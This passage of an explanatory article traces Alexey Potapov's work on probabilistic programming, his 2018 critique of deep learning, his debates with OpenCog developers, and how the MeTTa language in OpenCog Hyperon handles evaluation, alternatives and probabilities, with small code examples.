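In additional tests, neither kind of network worked well outside the range of its training problems. On the quadratic task, the networks had memorised examples and interpolated between them without learning division. A version with only one parent did about as well, so the benefit came from a trained step rather than from combining two solutions. Ordinary mathematics also solves these problems easily, and Potapov and Rodionov left using the method inside a PPL for later. They did conclude that not every probabilistic program can be compiled into a feedforward network (one that processes its input in a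 single pass).

### The 2018 case against deep learning

In a March 2018 talk, Potapov listed the weaknesses of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He said such networks were not Turing-complete, so they could not represent arbitrary regularities. They also generalized weakly, needed large training sets, could not learn from a single example, and were bad at high-level reasoning and planning.

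He immediately qualified this by noting that researchers were adding external memory to networks and training them to carry out algorithms, which he called an "apparent trend towards universal induction". But he thought gradient descent, the method of training a network through many small corrections, was "not enough to learn algorithms".

Trained networks have since found new algorithms. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. For two four-by-four matrices, Volker Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor builds on the game-playing program AlphaZero, in which a neural network guides a tree search.

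In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. By late 2026, trained networks were also writing long programs and solving open mathematical problems.

These results overturn Potapov's claim about reasoning and planning. His claim about learning from single examples also doesn't hold in general, since language models can pick up a new word or pattern from the text they are given. He also warned that an approach that didn't address efficient universal induction in mathematical or technical terms would most likely lead to "yet another narrow AI". Language models have become general tools mainly through training on huge amounts of text, without starting from a theory of universal induction.

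His remark about gradient descent was wrong as a forecast of what trained networks could do, but it may still hold for networks that have to carry out an algorithm through their own internal operations, as the ones he discussed were meant to. A language model can instead write the algorithm down and have a computer run it. His point about Turing-completeness still applies to a single pass through a fixed network, but a model that writes intermediate results and runs code can take as many steps as time and memory allow.

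Large training sets are still necessary, and the case for learned guidance in search looks stronger than in 2018. AlphaTensor still searches, but its network makes far better guesses than random mutation would. Its approach is closer to partial specialization than to a network that gives the answer in one step.

### Language models and probabilistic programs

Some researchers now combine language models with probabilistic programs. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) used a language model to translate English into a PPL. A statement becomes a condition, a question becomes a query, and background information can become a new definition. Ordinary probabilistic inference then works out the answer, such as who will probably win a tug-of-war match. Noah Goodman, the first author of the Church paper, was a co-author. The paper presents small illustrative examples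 and lists faster inference among the engineering problems still to solve. The language model removes much of the work of writing the program, but `query` can still be slow.

In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) use a probabilistic program to try alternatives to a language model's answer without calling the model again. In one example, a model asked to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime wrongly writes 0 + 2. When it wrote the 0, the model also assigned probabilities to other digits. Garg and colleagues replace the 0 with a random choice that uses those probabilities, so a sampler can try 2 + 2 with little compute. The method raised accuracy by up to 7% across three tests of mathematics and coding.

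Garg and colleagues' method resembles Batishcheva and Potapov's expression generator, but its probabilities are learned instead of set by hand. It changes only small parts, mainly digits and operators, of a program the model has already written, and assumes that these changes would not have affected what the model wrote next. Garg and colleagues tested it on fairly small models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and used a separate check to pick the best candidate.

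## From stored knowledge in OpenCog to the MeTTa language

Potapov argued in 2016 that no fixed interpreter can contain all the expertise that inference needs. In the same paper, he suggested storing that expertise instead as declarative knowledge, meaning facts and rules that a system can look up and combine. OpenCog already stored knowledge this way, in a graph called the Atomspace, and Potapov openly borrowed from it.

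### Facts that generate examples

Potapov began with the request to pick a random number. People might answer 7, −10 or pi, and he thought they rarely use anything like an unbiased universal machine to do it. Instead they know that integers are numbers, that pi is a real number, and so on. His proposed form `is-a` would record such facts:

```
(is-a real-number number)
(is-a integer number)
(is-a pi real-number)
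(is-a (normal 0 1) real-number)
```

The last line makes any draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 count as a real number. Together, the facts also form a generative model. To run `(sample number)`, the interpreter would choose at random between `real-number` and `integer`. If it chose `real-number`, it would then choose between pi and a draw from the normal distribution. With equal weights, pi has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Few people would say pi that often, but Potapov allowed for unequal weights, including ones that depend on the context.

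The links can also be recursive. For example, an empty list is a sequence, and so is a number followed by a sequence. With equal weights, the empty sequence has probability 1/2, sequences of one number 1/4 and sequences of two numbers 1/8. If the interpreter chooses `integer` before it builds the sequence, every element is an integer. Otherwise the sequence can mix integers with other numbers. Potapov compared this to people, who may also decide to use only integers when asked for a sequence of numbers.

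### Solving x + 5 = 10 without guessing

Blind sampling solves x + 5 = 10 in ten runs on average when x ranges from 0 to 9, and in a thousand when it ranges from 0 to 999. Potapov preferred to write `(sample integer)` so that the programmer wouldn't have to invent a range. The average number of runs then depends on how probable 5 is under the stored model of integers.

A cleverer interpreter could work backwards from the condition and find that x must be 5. Potapov accepted that this would work here but expected it to fail on less trivial problems. His alternative was to store a piece of algebra as knowledge:

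`(equivalence (= (+ $A $B) $C) (= $A (- $C $B)))`

The names beginning with `$` are variables that can match anything. Matching the left side to `(= (+ x 5) 10)` sets `$A` to x, `$B` to 5 and `$C` to 10. The right side then becomes `(= x (- 10 5))`, which simplifies to x = 5. The interpreter can do this only if it can treat the condition as data, so Potapov concluded that the entire program should go into something like the Atomspace.

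Probabilities are still needed with rewriting. If the condition were x² = 25, algebra would give 5 and −5, and their relative probabilities would still depend on the model of integers. Rewriting also requires its own search, so Potapov's proposal moves part of the inference problem from guessing values to choosing rules. An equivalence works in both directions, so a poorly designed system could keep turning x = 10 − 5 back into x + 5 = 10. If five rules apply at every step, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten steps. Potapov asked whether knowledge should also guide the matching and rewriting, and what form that knowledge should take, but left these questions open.

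### Logic, networks and crows

In his March 2018 talk, Potapov proposed combining an extended PPL with OpenCog. The language would represent both generative models and direct predictors, and it would have a "self-referential interpreter with controllable inference", so a program could examine the process that runs it and influence which possibilities that process explores. OpenCog would manage the specialized models the system learned. The slides present this as a plan and don't include a design for the interpreter.

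Two months later, Potapov was debating the details with OpenCog's developers. He worried that the project relied too heavily on formal logic and theorem proving. Linas Vepstas (2018), in the mailing-list thread *Re: new developer*, shared some of this concern but asked what the probabilities should apply to. He thought PPLs assigned them to parts of a function, such as the choice of a branch, and he wanted to assign them to whole patterns. He compared these patterns to jigsaw pieces, which fit together only in certain ways, as words do in a sentence or rules in a proof. Potapov replied that PPLs do assign probabilities to patterns, and that no choice of reference machine would solve the underlying problem.

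Goertzel defended logic as one workable route to AGI among several. He pointed to the Curry–Howard correspondence, a mathematical result that links proofs to programs, and joked that the difference between theorem proving and program learning was an "implementation detail". Potapov answered that the devil was in that detail, and gave an example. To recognise a black crow in a photograph, a system can use

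P(crow, black | image) ∝ P(crow, black) · P(image | crow, black).

OpenCog's probabilistic logic could handle the first factor on the right, which concerns how common black crows are. The second factor, which concerns how a black crow produces a particular set of pixels, is easy to describe with a program that draws crows but awkward with logical statements. Potapov conceded that reasoning in a PPL is about as awkward as processing images in logic.

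Goertzel wanted a neural network to process the image and pass its output to the logic engine, rather than using either method on raw pixels. He expected PPLs to suit procedural knowledge (how to do something) and logic to suit declarative knowledge. Potapov thought this division was too simple. A generative model doesn't specify how to calculate an answer, so it isn't quite procedural, but he hesitated to call it declarative either. They agreed that sampling alone would be too slow and that probabilistic logic could speed up inference over programs.

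The debate also exposed a practical obstacle in OpenCog. Its pattern matcher could search Atoms, but these were slow to create, while Values could change quickly but were not searchable. The activity of a neural network needs to be both searchable and quick to change. Potapov's example was a question about the colour of the dress worn by a girl standing to the left of a man in a blue coat. He wanted the system to check "left of" while answering the question, and only for the relevant people.

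Vepstas thought that storing everything might be manageable. A hundred objects with a hundred properties each make 10,000 facts, and OpenCog could add about 100,000 Atoms a second. Potapov countered that someone might ask about a speck of dust or the thread in a button, so an image could contain thousands or even millions of objects. Vepstas also suggested that a search could fetch a Value, such as an object's position, when needed, using links whose meaning was open to logical reasoning. This was closer to what Potapov wanted, but he objected to writing each link by hand because he thought the system should learn most of them.

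### How MeTTa evaluates a program

OpenCog's developers later redesigned the system as Hyperon. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it in *OpenCog Hyperon* as mostly a fresh start that keeps similar cognitive principles. Its language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk, which Goertzel announced in October 2021 in *Meta Type Talk (Hyperon) language description online*. Developers of the old system had manipulated the Atomspace with scripts in Scheme, Python, Haskell or C++. In Hyperon they would write MeTTa programs, which would have the same form as the contents of the Atomspace, so the system's learning and reasoning methods could also work on the programs.

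According to TrueAGI's *MeTTa language specification*, the interpreter stores each expression in the Atomspace, except those that begin with `!`, which it evaluates. A function definition is a stored equality. To evaluate an expression, the interpreter looks for equalities whose left side matches it, then evaluates their right sides. If nothing matches, the expression stays as it is. Some expressions begin with a grounded atom, which is connected to code outside MeTTa. For example, the `+` in `(+ 1 2)` calls an ordinary addition function.

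This is enough to express Potapov's 2016 algebra rule almost unchanged:

```
(: solve (-> Atom Number))
(= (solve (equals (+ $a $b) $c)) (- $c $b))
!(solve (equals (+ x 5) 10))
```

The first line stops the interpreter from evaluating the equation before passing it to `solve`. The interpreter then uses the stored equality to rewrite the request as `(- 10 5)`, which evaluates to 5. The programmer still has to choose the rule by calling `solve`, so MeTTa does not resolve the question that Potapov left open.

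Several equalities can match the same expression, and then MeTTa returns every result. SingularityNET illustrates this with a function called `bin`:

```
(= (bin) 0)
(= (bin) 1)
!(bin)
```

Evaluating `(bin)` gives both 0 and 1. If `triple` repeats its argument three times, `(triple (bin))` gives (0 0 0) and (1 1 1), because the interpreter evaluates `bin` before copying the result. A pair with two separate calls to `bin` gives all four combinations of 0 and 1.

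A coin flip in Church, the language of Goodman and colleagues, has the same pattern of possible outcomes as `bin` in MeTTa. Copying one flip three times gives three heads or three tails, while two separate flips have four possible outcomes. But Church draws one outcome per run, whereas MeTTa returns them all, so 20 calls to `bin` give 1,048,576 combinations.

MeTTa's results also have no probabilities. Each consists of an expression and the values of its variables. The difference matters as soon as one choice leads to another, as in this smaller version of Potapov's number example:

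```
(= (number) (real))
(= (number) (integer))
(= (real) pi)
(= (real) 1.5)
(= (integer) 7)
```

Evaluating `(number)` returns pi, 1.5 and 7. Under the 2016 proposal with equal weights, 7 would have probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. MeTTa's list omits these probabilities, and counting the results would wrongly give each 1/3. To get the right probabilities, a programmer has to store the weights and multiply them along each path. A normal distribution has infinitely many possible values, so a program can't list them all and would need a grounded function to draw random numbers.

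Leaving this to the programmer fits MeTTa's design. In *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, Goertzel (2021) explains that MeTTa provides only basic, general facilities. He expected most programming to be done in more specialized languages built on top of it.

### Control over the alternatives

MeTTa comes closer to the 2018 plan in letting programs control evaluation. TrueAGI's *Minimal MeTTa specification* defines a small set of instructions for writing a MeTTa interpreter in MeTTa itself. The interpreter keeps a list of possible ways to continue and pursues all of them. The `collapse-bind` instruction collects these alternatives so that a program can inspect them and discard some, and `superpose-bind` puts the rest back on the list.

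How early a program discards alternatives greatly affects how many it generates. To find 20 ones from 20 calls to `bin`, it could generate all 1,048,576 combinations and then discard all but one. If it removed the zeros after each call, it would generate only 40 alternatives. It is obvious what to discard in this example, but it usually isn't in a harder problem such as the subset-sum task, and the instructions provide no strategy for choosing.

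An interpreter written in minimal MeTTa was slow, so the developers rewrote it in Rust. The Rust version still breaks evaluation into steps that a program can control.

### A formal model with random choices

Warrell, Potapov and colleagues (2022) treated probability more directly in *A meta-probabilistic-programming language*. They wanted an AGI to be able to learn new ways of reasoning as well as new facts, so they defined a formal model of MeTTa. In this model, a program is a metagraph, which is a graph whose links can also connect to other links. Each step of evaluation rewrites part of the metagraph.

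They then sketched how this model could imitate other formal languages step by step. One of these languages has probabilistic dependent types. A type is a category such as "number", and a dependent type can refer to a value, as in "list of length 3". In this language, random_ρ(a, b) becomes a with probability ρ and b with probability 1 − ρ. If a is a number and b is a word, the whole expression has the type "number or word". The construct `thunk` packages an expression as a distribution without running it, and `sample` runs it.

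To represent the random choice in their model of MeTTa, Warrell and colleagues used two equalities:

```
(= (random $a $b) $a)
(= (random $a $b) $b)
```

These preserve both outcomes but lose ρ, so a fair coin looks the same as one that lands heads 90% of the time. Warrell and colleagues acknowledge the loss and describe adding a probability to each state as straightforward. Recording the probabilities probably is, but the slow part of probabilistic programming is finding the outcomes worth keeping, and they left evaluation by sampling for later work.

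They also had a computer check a proof that two ways of evaluating a small language agree. The language had `sample`, `thunk`, two constants and a function that swaps the constants. It had no random choice, and expressions could have at most three parts. The proof shows that the method can work on a small case, but it doesn't establish the correspondence for the full probabilistic language.

### Where MeTTa's features came from

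Potapov's part in creating MeTTa is well documented. Warrell and colleagues cite him as the author of its 2021 specification, and Goertzel (2021), in *MeTTa, multigraph rewriting, (infinity,1)-topos etc*, refers to "Alexey's prior MeTTa spec document". It is harder to establish whether his work on PPLs shaped particular features. Goertzel's October announcement lists probabilistic dependent types as something MeTTa should support, but doesn't mention Potapov's PPL papers. The 2022 paper, which Potapov co-wrote, cites his MeTTa specification but none of his earlier work, and credits its probabilistic type system to a 2018 paper by Jonathan Warrell and Mark Gerstein.

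Several features do resemble his earlier proposals, but in each case there is another plausible source:

| Feature of MeTTa | Potapov's earlier proposal | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and knowledge in one graph | Put the whole program in a store like the Atomspace (2016) | OpenCog's Atomspace |
| Evaluation by matching stored equalities | Rewrite conditions using stored equivalences (2016) | OpenCog's pattern matcher and equivalence links |
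| Grounded atoms that call outside code | Connect neural networks to pattern matching (2018) | OpenCog's grounded predicates, which already called outside code |
| Programs that control their own evaluation | Self-referential interpreter with controllable inference (2018) | OpenCog's work on learning to guide inference |
| Gradual and dependent types | Absent from the 2016 and 2018 proposals | Type theory |

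Potapov took much of this from OpenCog. He compared his `is-a` links to OpenCog's inheritance links and described OpenCog-like pattern matching as the next step for his approach. Most likely, then, ideas moved in both directions and he brought a long-standing interest in PPLs to the design of MeTTa. The documents do not show that MeTTa grew out of his PPL experiments.

Others made substantial contributions to MeTTa. Goertzel worked out how to describe it as a set of rules for rewriting metagraphs. *Meta-MeTTa* (Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues, 2023) gives precise rules for evaluating MeTTa programs, so that developers can check whether their implementations are correct. It describes MeTTa as a joint project of SingularityNET and another company, F1R3FLY.io.

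### Probabilistic inference in MeTTa today

A promotional page, *The MeTTa Programming Language*, describes MeTTa as combining functional, logical and probabilistic programming and, more precisely, as a language that "supports implementing different inference systems". The core language has no equivalent of Church's `query`. To build one, a programmer would have to add weights, discard the alternatives that fail the condition, rescale the remaining weights to sum to one, and find a way to avoid listing every alternative.

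Hyperon's main approach to uncertainty is Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), which Goertzel defended in 2018. PLN attaches a strength and a confidence to a statement such as "crows are black" and uses formulas to calculate these values for new conclusions. This is probabilistic inference, but it doesn't require the data-generating program that was central to Potapov's idea.

Much of the current work on MeTTa concerns speed and scale. The Hyperon project's forum lists Hyperon Experimental, the reference interpreter, for trying out the language and its connections to neural networks, and a distributed Atomspace for very large collections of knowledge. PeTTa, a newer implementation, translates MeTTa into Prolog, a logic programming language that finds alternative answers by going back to an earlier choice and trying the next option. This suits MeTTa, which can return several results, and can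 make searches faster, but standard Prolog doesn't attach probabilities to its answers either. An extension called ProbLog does, though in the 2018 debate Potapov thought it far from convenient for modelling raw data such as a series of sunspot counts.
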